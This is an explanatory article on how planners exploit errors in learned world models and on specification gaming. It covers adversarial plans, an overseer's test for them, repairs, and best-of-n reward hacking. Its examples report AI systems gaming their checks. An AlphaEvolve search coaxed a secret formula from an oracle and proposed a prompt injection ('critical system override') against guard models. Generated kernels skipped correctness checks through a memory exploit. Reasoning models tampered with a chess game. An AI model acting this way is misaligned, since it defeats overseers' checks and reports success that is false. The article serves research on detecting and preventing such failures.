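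Many planners choose from a finite list, where slight variations are unavailable and the theorem does not apply. Earlier work on reward hacking suggested that finite lists might be safe. In reward hacking, one policy scores higher than another under the stated reward but lower under the reward the designers intended. Joar Skalse and colleagues had shown that, under mild conditions, every finite set of policies allows a stated reward that differs from the intended one without reversing any preference, for example by treating two policies as equal when one is slightly better.

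World models have no such general guarantee. In the counterexample in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, one policy earns a reward at every step, one at some steps and one never. Every possible world model ranks these three policies in the same order, so no model can rank them differently and still be safe. But no model is exploitable in this example either. A finite list of policies may therefore be safe from exploitation even without the guarantee, but someone has to check each case.

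Any mistaken preference that comes from model exploitation could also come from a wrong reward function in an agent with a perfect world model. But a wrong reward can cause mistakes that model errors cannot. For example, suppose the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and each policy always presses one particular button. Errors in predicting what happens next cannot change how the agent ranks the policies, but a wrong reward can, even if the world model is perfect.

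### The safe planning horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also gives a condition under which no reversal is large. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all situations and actions, between the model's predicted probabilities for the next state and the true ones. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count, where γ is the discount factor. No two policies can then be reversed by more than ε both in reality and in the model, provided that

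1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability (δ = 0.01) and the designers tolerate reversals of up to 1 unit of reward (ε = 1), the safe horizon is 11 steps. A model 100 times as accurate extends the safe horizon to 101 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), so planning ten times as far requires a model about 100 times as accurate.

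This rule is hard to apply to a learned model because δ is the largest error across all situations, including untested ones. The theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions, which most robots do not have.

### How much the theorem proves

The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists in a large set of policies. It doesn't show that a planner will find the pair or that the resulting loss will be large. Among policies that are all within ε of the best, for example, choosing the wrong one loses at most ε.

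In the paper's examples, actual reversals can be much smaller than the worst case. The examples use a three-state environment in which the total reward cannot exceed 10. For two exploitable models, the safe-horizon theorem allows reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. Another model misplaced up to 14% of the probability but produced no reversals.

The optimizer's curse explains why a planner might find a reversal, since the planner selects for errors in an action's favour. But a planner can overrate an action without choosing a worse one. The overrating is largest when all the options are equally good, and then no choice is worse than another. Viakhirev and colleagues measured both the overrating and the loss in accuracy when choosing among eight ways of running a language model. With eight test questions per candidate on a difficult benchmark,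 the winner's score was 18.9 percentage points above the best candidate's true accuracy, but the winner's own true accuracy was only 2.5 points below the best.

The loss is likely to be large when the worse actions also have the larger errors, as with the unfamiliar routes. Planners can also fail for reasons other than exploitation. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found many failures in which the world model would have rated a working plan highest, but the search never tried it.

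### Replies to the problem

To correct for selection, Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what one expected before the analysis. This pulls uncertain estimates further towards the expected value than reliable ones. Suppose the robot's designers expect routes to succeed 55% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The estimate for an unfamiliar route might then drop from 70% to 58%, while the estimate for a familiar one drops only from 63% to 62%, so the search selects the familiar route.

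Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about this remedy, object that its result depends on the expectations one starts with. They also note that the correction often leaves the same option on top, for instance when all the estimates are equally uncertain and start from the same expectation. The overseer then gets a less inflated estimate, but the agent does the same thing. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 test questions, a correction of this kind cut the average overstatement from 5.0 points to 0.6, but over whole runs, the corrected rules they tested for accepting changes did not beat keeping the best scorer.

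Another option is to score the winner again with data that wasn't used to select it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that this brings the bias close to zero but leaves less data for the selection. A planner could rescore its chosen action with a second world model, but this helps only to the extent that the second model's errors differ from the first's.

Building a more accurate world model helps if it reduces the errors that differ between candidate plans. Lu and colleagues continued training world models in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the planner's choices improved significantly in only seven. On a block-pushing task, combining three separately trained versions of a model raised success from 89.6% to 92.0%, while searching three times as many candidates with a single version reached 89.3%. Even exact predictions cannot fix a search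 that misses good plans. *IMWM* (2026) reports that replacing a learned model with the true dynamics barely improved its planner.

**Planning over shorter horizons** gives prediction errors less time to accumulate, but the agent then has to ignore later consequences or rely on a value estimate for them, which is usually learned too. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns for several planners. The planners overestimated returns by about 2.1 when planning 10 steps ahead and about 2.5 when planning 30 steps ahead. The value estimate's training probably made it optimistic, and a shorter horizon does not remove that source of error.

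Replanning from real observations lets an agent correct a wrong prediction before the error accumulates. But each new plan is also selected by a search, so it also tends to be overrated. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that replans every few steps as it moves through a maze. As the planner used more computation on each plan, the difference between predicted and actual results grew from 8.6 to 16.7, while the actual results soon stopped improving. Replanning also comes too late if the first action cannot be undone. A robot wedged in a gap will observe that its prediction was wrong, but it may have no action that gets it out.

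## Testing for plans that work only in the world model

An adversarial plan is one that the world model predicts will reach the goal but that fails when the agent carries it out. The term comes from image recognition, where people can optimise a picture until a classifier confidently gives it the wrong label. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. A planner similarly optimises actions against a world model. Someone has to execute the resulting plan, preferably in a simulator, to find out whether it works or is adversarial.

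### Early cases

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all. It could also extinguish fireballs by moving in a certain way as they started to form.

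A setting called temperature controlled how random the learned game was. At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the learned game but only 193 in the real one, where an agent that moved at random averaged 210. At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one. The extra randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, but at 1.30 the learned game became too difficult and survival in the real game fell to 753 steps. Exploitation only partly explains the result at 0.10, because at that setting the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the agent did.

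*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in agents that plan before they act. In one task, the agent had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor by adjusting three valves. Its world model had learned from about half a million steps of operation under conventional controllers. The optimised plan changed the valve settings abruptly, and the reactor behaved very differently from the model's prediction and exceeded its pressure limit.

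They then added a penalty for plans that did not resemble past operation. With the penalty, the reactor reached its target in about ten hours, much faster than under the conventional controllers. But in other tasks, agents with the penalty learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, probably because it discouraged them from trying anything new.

### Executing the plan after every round of search

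Tian and colleagues tested world models that other teams had released. In two of their three main tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. In the third, Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. They used DINO-WM to make predictions for 148 Wall problems, and LeWM, another world model that learns from images, for 200 problems each in TwoRoom and Cube.

The planner used the cross-entropy method. In each of 30 rounds, it sampled 300 sequences of 25 actions, kept the 30 whose predicted final states were closest to the goal, and used them to update the distribution it sampled from. Its plan after any round was the average of the updated distribution.

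An agent would normally execute only the plan from the last round. Tian and colleagues instead reset the simulator to the starting position 30 times and executed the plan from each round. They could then compare the predicted cost of each plan with its true cost, which they calculated with the same formula from the state the simulator actually reached.

On Wall, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds and then fell to 0.39 after 30. Extending the search to 60 rounds lowered it to 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling over the 30 rounds, while the true cost rose after round 11. The decline in success rate was smaller on the other tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

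They also executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall to measure how much of the predicted difference between plans was real. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. By then the planner was choosing between candidates mostly based on the model's errors, as the theory of selection error would suggest.

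### The adversarial rate

Tian and colleagues turn this experiment into a test that an overseer can run on any planner whose plans can be executed safely:

1. Collect problems, each with a starting position and a goal, that resemble those the agent will face. About 50 are enough for a first look.
2. Run the planner once on each problem with its usual search budget, and save the plan and its predicted cost after every round.
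3. Return to the starting position and execute each saved plan to the end without replanning. Record its true cost and whether it reached the goal.
4. Count the problems that at least one saved plan solved.
5. Count how many of these the final plan fails, and divide by the number from step 4. The result is the adversarial rate.

For DINO-WM on Wall, at least one plan worked in 122 of the 148 problems. The final plan failed in 64 of those 122, an adversarial rate of 52%. It worked in the other 58, a success rate of 39% across all 148 problems. In all 61 problems where the failing plan could be compared with the working plan it replaced, the failing plan had a lower predicted cost.

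They applied the test to thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The second planner, MPPI (model predictive path integral control), averages all its candidates, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

| Task | World model | Adversarial rate, cross-entropy method | Adversarial rate, MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% | 68% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% | 32% |
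| Reacher (simulated arm) | LeWM | 47% | not tested |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% | 17% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% | 7% |
| PushT (pushing a block) | LeWM | 8% | not tested |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% | not tested |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% | not tested |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% | not tested |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. A world model and planner that are harmless on one task can lose half of the solved problems on another, so an overseer needs the loss rate for the agent's own task. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that plans from the cross-entropy method did almost exactly as well as DINO-WM predicted, and suggested that the method was more robust to model errors. They measured this on PointMaze, where the adversarial rate is also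 0%.

The adversarial rate can overstate how much plans get worse during the search, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 30 plans works and then as lost if the last plan fails. If each plan had an independent 10% chance of success throughout the search, about 96% of problems would count as solved and the adversarial rate would be about 90%, even though the plans never got worse. On Wall, success fell from 0.56 to 0.39, a net loss of about 25 problems, so some of the 64 lost problems may be ones where a plan worked only briefly. An overseer should also look at the success rate and the true cost after each round.

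The rate also leaves out problems that no plan solved. On Wall there were 26 of these, and in total the final plan failed in 90 of 148 problems. A low rate from a small test is uncertain. DINO-WM solved 46 PushT problems and lost none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

### Why a convincing prediction is weak evidence

Spotting adversarial plans without executing them would take fewer resources. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this on problems that an earlier round had solved, where the later plan either still worked or had become adversarial. Given one working plan and one failing plan, an overseer who picked the one with the higher predicted cost as the failure would be right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, barely better than guessing.

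Measuring how far the predicted final state is from anything in the training data did no better, at 47% and 46%. The best of several other tests for unfamiliar predictions reached 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. These tests fail because the search has already optimised the predicted final state to look like the goal, whether or not the plan works. On Cube, the predicted final states of 95% of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as a real picture is. A predicted video of the delivery robot arriving in the next room would therefore be weak evidence that it will get there.

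Jia and colleagues found that the cost formula itself was not the problem on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The formula distinguished failures from successes 94% of the time when applied to the state the robot actually reached, but 54% of the time when applied to the model's prediction of that state.

The planned actions are slightly more useful than the predicted states for detecting adversarial plans. On Wall, these plans tend to use actions larger than any in the training data, and the share of such actions identified the failing plan 63% of the time. Clipping every action to the training range reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range. The remaining failures combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts, so no limit on single actions can exclude them. Clipping also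 lowered the success rate on Cube and TwoRoom.

An overseer also can't rely on the world model's accuracy on recorded data, because the errors that mislead a planner are rare there, as Pham and Bera (2026) point out in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) deliberately altered the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, of a world model for balancing a pole on a cart. The agent's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's score for predicting recorded data improved slightly. This shows that a model can predict recorded data better and still lead to worse plans, but not that ordinary training often produces such models.

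### Telling bad predictions from too little search

Planning can also fail because the planner never tried a good plan, in which case more search might help. Jia and colleagues distinguish the two cases by calculating the predicted cost of a solution known to work, such as a recorded demonstration. If this is lower than the predicted cost of every plan the planner tried, the search missed a plan that scores better under the model. Otherwise, at least one plan the planner tried had a predicted cost as low as the known solution's, or lower.

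On PushT with DINO-WM, the search had missed a better-rated solution in 29 of 34 failures. Searching with four times as many candidates raised the number of solved problems from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, all 67 failures came from errors in the model's ratings. The larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of solved tasks went from 45 to 43. With a second world model, the number of solved tasks rose from 27 to 34 under the larger search, which could be chance.

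The two tests check for different things, and a plan can fail both. For example, a plan may be adversarial even though the model would have given a known solution an even better rating. Jia and colleagues' test needs a known solution for each problem, but it can show whether a larger search budget is worth trying.

Jia and colleagues also found that changing only the model can change the cause of failure. Teams often compress a network by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it run faster. When DINO-WM's predictor was compressed to 6 bits per number, the share of PushT failures caused by bad ratings rose from 22% to 80%. JEPA-WM did not show this change until it was compressed to 4 bits. A team that tests the full model but deploys a compressed one should therefore repeat the test on the compressed model.

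Some plans fail because the planner does not look far enough ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the world model with the real simulator, so that every prediction was correct, and let the planner look five steps ahead. Success fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty, so repairing the world model would not have helped in these cases.

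### Repairs on the Wall task

Tian and colleagues compared several repairs on the same Wall problems. The figures are for executing the final plan without replanning.

| Repair | Success rate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | – |
| Clip actions to the training range | 0.52 | knowing the range |
| Stop the search early | 0.56 | test problems for choosing when to stop |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 0.61 | training four more predictors |
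| Round-trip check | 0.76 | training one small network |
| Fine-tune on corrected position labels | 0.82 | finding and correcting the faulty labels |

The last row affects how much weight to give the Wall results. In the training data, the pictures showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded a move of only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected labels cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%, while the same fine-tuning on the original labels hardly helped.

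Much of the most striking result therefore comes from a fault in one dataset. But the model's accuracy on held-out data looked normal, so a team could easily have released it without noticing the problem. Tian and colleagues also report no such fault behind the 47% rate on Reacher or the 16% rate on Cube.

### The round-trip check

The round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions match the movements that the world model predicts for them. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on recorded data to look at two successive states and estimate what the agent did in between. During planning, they give this network the predicted states and compare its estimate with the planned actions. A mismatch adds to the plan's cost:

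cost used for planning = predicted cost + β · (σ_cost / σ_mismatch) · mismatch

Here σ_cost and σ_mismatch are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch across the current candidates. Their ratio puts the cost and the mismatch on the same scale. β sets the strength of the penalty, and the designers choose it using separate problems.

The idea builds on *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which compares each action separately. The world models that Tian and colleagues tested predict only one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same state. For example, an agent that moves three steps right and then one left ends up in the same place as one that moves left first. Only the net movement can be inferred from the two states, so the round-trip check compares the sum of the five actions. On Wall, the success rate was 0.64 when the check compared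 single actions and 0.76 when it compared the sum.

The check works if adversarial plans have larger mismatches than working plans, by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference for the adversarial ones. It does not have to identify every adversarial plan. On Wall, it reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Success rose from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, and from 0.56 to 0.94 for the MPPI planner on Wall with JEPA-WM. Training the network took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and using it added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time, respectively.

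The check helped much less on Reacher, where success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. The actions there are forces on the arm's joints, and their effects do not simply add up. The check also brought no significant gain for the six planners with low adversarial rates, and success fell from 0.67 to 0.52 with JEPA-WM on PushT. It makes sense to measure the adversarial rate first and add the check only where the rate is high.

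A planner can also exploit errors in a learned check, a danger Boney and colleagues point out for learned penalties in general. When Tian and colleagues extended the search on Wall from 30 to 60 rounds with the check in place, success fell from 0.76 to 0.65. An overseer should therefore measure the rate again after adding a repair and whenever the search budget grows.

### Fine-tuning the world model

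If a planner keeps finding plans that the model mispredicts, one possible fix is to train the model on those plans. Agrawal and colleagues tried this and called it online world modelling. They ran the planner, executed its plans in a simulator, and fine-tuned DINO-WM on the results. Their planner used gradient descent, which repeatedly uses the model to calculate how to change each action to lower the predicted cost, and adjusts the actions slightly each time.

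Fine-tuning left the success rate unchanged at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall. On PointMaze, the rate rose from 68% to 88%, still below the 92% that the cross-entropy method reached with the original model. The researchers conclude that covering more of the situations the planner encounters is not enough, but they made only one pass over the new trajectories, so a longer process might do better.

A second method, adversarial world modelling, takes each recorded step and makes the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's prediction error. It then trains the model to predict the original next state anyway. This makes the predictions less sensitive to small changes in the actions, which leaves fewer false optima for gradient descent to find. Success rose to 92% on PushT, 98% on PointMaze and 96% on Wall. The method needs no simulator, and one pass through the data took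 14 minutes for Wall and two hours for PointMaze. If the changes are too large, performance can fall, because the model learns to ignore differences that matter.

These success rates come from 50 trials per task, with replanning. They show that the fine-tuned model supports better control, but they don't measure how often a single search still produces an adversarial plan.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

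An ensemble is a group of world models trained separately for the same task. Their predictions should agree where training data is plentiful and differ where it is sparse. A planner can subtract a penalty for disagreement from each plan's value, which favors plans with similar predicted outcomes across the models.

Penalizing disagreement between models fails when they make the same mistake. In Tian and colleagues' comparison on Wall, the penalty raised success to 0.61, well below the rate with the round-trip check. If the extra predictors learned from the same faulty position labels, they would agree on the wrong answer. *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes another weakness in world models that predict many steps ahead in their own internal representation. As errors accumulate, disagreement about each step stops tracking them, and the model overestimates the reward.

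An ensemble without a suitable penalty may not protect the agent. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot collided in 38% of episodes when it planned with a three-model ensemble, compared with 12% to 18% when it planned with any of three single models. This happened even though the ensemble predicted more accurately than two of the single models. Boney and colleagues found that gradient descent with an ensemble failed completely on a simulated running robot, but worked when they added their penalty for unfamiliar plans. An overseer can use disagreement between models as one warning sign, but agreement among models trained on the same data is not strong evidence that a plan is safe.

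### Replanning

Agents that replan can often recover from a bad plan, which makes bad plans harder to notice. On Wall, the released planner stops each search after 10 rounds, before most of the decline sets in. Tian and colleagues found that its first plan solved 54% of problems, and a second plan brought the total to 88%. With the round-trip check, the first plan solved 66% and the total was 89%. Someone comparing only the totals would miss that the agent carried out more failing plans without the check.

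How much replanning helps depends on the task. On Cube, the agent reached 70% with replanning alone and 81% with the check added. Alrasheed and colleagues found that on robot-arm tasks with distant goals, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30%, because each new plan still covered only a few steps. Boney and colleagues warn that replanning can make exploitation worse. Their planner started each search from the previous solution, so the search in effect ran for longer and had more chance to find the model's errors.

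An overseer should therefore ask for the success rate of the first plan as well as the final result, unless a failed plan delays the robot by only a few seconds.

### From simulators to real robots

Tian et al. and Jia et al. executed all their plans in simulators, where they could repeatedly return to exactly the same starting position. The Wall test alone took 4,440 executions. At one minute each, these would take a physical robot 74 hours, plus time to put everything back in place, and some failing plans might damage the robot. A team could execute the plans from only a few rounds in a closed-off area, but it would miss problems solved only in the other rounds and might underestimate the adversarial rate. If the team uses a simulator instead, a plan that works there may still fail in the building.

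Evidence from real-robot data is limited. Jia and colleagues tested two world models trained on recordings of real robots, including *V-JEPA 2-AC*, in a simulated kitchen. Every failure they diagnosed came from the model's ratings, but the tasks were so easy that a robot standing still solved 69 of 90. Alrasheed and colleagues used 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm to test whether world models rate the recorded actions above random ones. *V-JEPA 2-AC* did so when the target was one step ahead, but was close to chance at ten steps. Nobody executed the random actions, so the test shows a weakness in the ratings but not how often it would make a plan fail.

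Tian and colleagues expect the same behaviour wherever a planner optimises against a learned model. They tested two planners that sample whole sequences of actions, and did not test tree search or language agents that simulate web pages. They also counted any plan that reached the goal as a success, however it got there.

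## Catching plans that meet the stated goal in an unintended way

Executing a plan shows whether the world model predicted the result correctly, but not whether the designers wanted that result. Even with a perfect world model, a planner can meet the stated goal in a way the designers did not intend, which is called specification gaming. Better predictions can make this more likely, because they help the planner find unintended plans that really do score well.

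### A wrong prediction and a wrong goal

Suppose the delivery robot's designers attach a radio tag to each parcel and put a reader on the recipient's desk. The reader records a delivery when the tag comes within three metres. The planner compares three plans to find the one that produces this record soonest.

| Plan | Predicted time of the record | Actual time of the record | Parcel on the desk? |
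|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the door | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | yes |
| Go through the gap | 25 seconds | never, the robot gets stuck | no |
| Stop at the wall behind the desk | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | no |

The planner ranks the third plan highest because radio waves pass through the wall. An overseer who executes all three plans and compares predicted with actual times will catch the gap plan. The wall plan passes this test and would count as a success under the adversarial rate from the previous section, so someone has to look at the desk to catch it.

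Checking only the desk isn't enough either, because both failures look the same from there but need different repairs. Preventing the gap plan takes a better world model, while preventing the wall plan takes a better goal, such as one that requires the recipient to confirm the delivery. With a perfect world model, the agent would rule out the gap plan but still rank the wall plan first.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's verifiers

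Some of the clearest cases come from systems that run every candidate and score the actual result. These systems don't rely on a learned world model, so a false success has to come from the scoring or the task.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches over computer programs. A language model proposes changes to existing programs, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the high-scoring versions become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems, where it matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

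Some flaws arose because a verifier checked a condition at only finitely many points when it had to hold at infinitely many. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, but the verifier checks it only at whole numbers. The function −sin²(πx) would pass because it is zero at every whole number, even though it is negative everywhere else.

Georgiev and colleagues designed several scores to block tricks of this kind. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube, so that the search couldn't exploit rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders. For a problem about points and lines, they allowed only whole-number coordinates for the points and rational slopes and intercepts for the lines, which makes the arithmetic exact. This second restriction also excludes some legitimate solutions.

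In another experiment, the evolved programs had to guess a hidden function. A program gained 1,000 units for each correct guess and lost 1 unit each time it evaluated the function at a point. For 10 units, it could ask a simple question of an oracle, a cheap language model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it. Early programs asked whether the function was periodic or a polynomial. Later ones worded their questions so that the oracle gave away the formula, for example by saying it was easy to tell whether 1/(x+6) is periodic. The highest-scoring programs got the formula out of the oracle as fast as possible.

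The leak did not show in the score, but it was obvious in the oracle's replies. The team fixed it by treating any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". The cheap oracle still gave many wrong answers, and the resulting program was less reliable than the team had hoped.

An exploit can also outscore a correct solution. The team invented a puzzle with three guards and three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes/no questions before opening a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of prizes and guards. Cheap language models played the guards.

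Within minutes, the search found a strategy that is logically certain to win $110. It scored only $83 because the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the score to $94. The language model proposing the changes then suggested prompt injection, inserting text that overrides another model's instructions. A question containing the words "critical system override" and an order to answer truthfully scored the full $110. The change of approach was easy to notice because the model described it in its notes. Georgiev and colleagues don't describe a fix, but with more reliable guards the honest strategy would also have scored $110.

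A narrow set of test cases caused a less obvious failure. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. The prompt asked for a construction for every n, but the score counted only values of n that are perfect squares. When the team ran one of the resulting programs on all sizes, it was optimal for perfect squares but inconsistent for the rest. Scoring every size would be the natural fix, and the team suggests it as the next experiment.

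### Kernels that passed without doing the work

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, which searches for faster kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Language models propose new versions of a kernel, and the system looks for ones that run faster while producing the same output as a reference program (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). The tasks came from KernelBench, a public set of 250. *The AI CUDA Engineer* reports kernels at least 50 times as fast as the reference for some operations.

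An outside user on Twitter then tested the kernels and helped identify a memory exploit in the evaluation code that had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a trick of this type, in which the kernel computes nothing and the evaluation code reads the reference program's answer, still in the same memory, as the kernel's output.

Sakana AI made its evaluation code more robust and promised to revise its results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company apologised and said the system could also find exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

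In the later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an updated system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times once they excluded the flawed tasks.

One kernel was 124 times as fast as its reference program. Its task applied softmax, which scales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, to a list with only one number. The result is always 1, and the remaining steps turn it into another fixed number, so the kernel could write a constant without using the input. Another kernel was 51 times as fast as its reference at multiplying by a diagonal matrix. It did the calculation, but the reference was needlessly slow.

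The 51-fold speedup could be useful to someone who runs the slow code, but it is weak evidence of how well the system writes kernels. Whether it counts as specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted to measure. KernelBench kept some tasks with redundant operations because real programs contain them too.

Lange and colleagues excluded tasks whose outputs barely change with the input and tested kernels with several inputs and starting conditions. They also ran finished kernels on input sizes the search had not used. The kernels for two simple operations did worse on the new sizes, while those for a more complex block of an image-recognition network kept their advantage.

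Such flaws are common in tests for language agents. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a computer terminal. Given only the task description, leading models could exploit the verifier in 323 of them, or 16%.

Agents can also meet a stated goal in an unintended way without using a planner. In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked language models trained to reason step by step to win against a strong chess program. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of outplaying the opponent. The study did not involve explicit tree search, so switching off a planner would not have prevented the tampering.

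### How true reward rises and falls in best-of-n

With best-of-n, researchers can measure how the damage grows with the amount of search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, which the system uses to select an output, from the true reward, which is the quality people want. As n grows, the proxy reward of the selected output keeps rising, but the true reward often rises at first and then falls.

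To see why, rank all possible outputs by proxy reward, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. Let r(u) be the average true reward of outputs at rank u. The expected true reward of the best of n is then

∫₀¹ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the top ranks. More search keeps helping if those ranks contain good outputs, but eventually does harm if they contain exploits.

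In an invented example, the true reward equals an output's rank for the lower 95% of outputs and is zero for the top 5%, which are exploits.

| n | Winner's average rank | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 92% | 0.07 |

The best choice is n = 4. If only 1% of outputs were exploits, it would be 9 or 10. In this example, the best n is roughly one divided by the square root of the exploits' share of outputs, so exploits must be a hundred times rarer to justify drawing ten times as many samples.

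Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. They call reward hacking inevitable, but under the theorem the true reward could also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. An overseer can use this result to estimate roughly where a peak lies from measurements at a few values of n.

They also looked for the pattern with trained reward models. A larger reward model served as the true reward, and much smaller models learned from its preferences. In some runs, a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately wrong. The true reward rose and then fell in some runs. When the small model consistently disagreed with the large one, the best choice was not to select at all.

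### Hedging and pessimism

Khalaf and colleagues' remedy is to hedge, which means relying less on the proxy reward. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which the true reward stops rising by solving

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

It can also tune a softer form of best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · proxy reward). At λ = 0 every output is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

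They tested the softer form on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the proxy reward made misleading for the highest-scoring responses. When only the top 5% were affected, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. To use HedgeTune, a team needs true-reward scores for a sample of outputs, perhaps from people or a slower, better evaluator.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the score of unusual responses, a form of pessimism. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract it from the score:

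score used for selection = proxy reward − λ · prediction error

They generated up to 512 answers per question with a small language model and counted how often the selected answer was correct. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
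| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, although the network had trained only on GSM8K answers. Part of the benefit on those two benchmarks came from relying less on a poor reward model.

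The penalty applies to unfamiliar responses, whether or not they are exploits. It can therefore rule out a better answer that is unusual and fail to stop an exploit that looks ordinary. An overseer who values unusual actions would have to weigh the loss of useful ones against the protection the penalty provides.

### Turner's argument against searching for high ratings

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) and related essays that it is a mistake to design agents to find plans an evaluator rates highly, whether the evaluator is a person, a learned model or a simulated committee of experts. On this view, improving the evaluator when search finds its mistakes does not fix the design.

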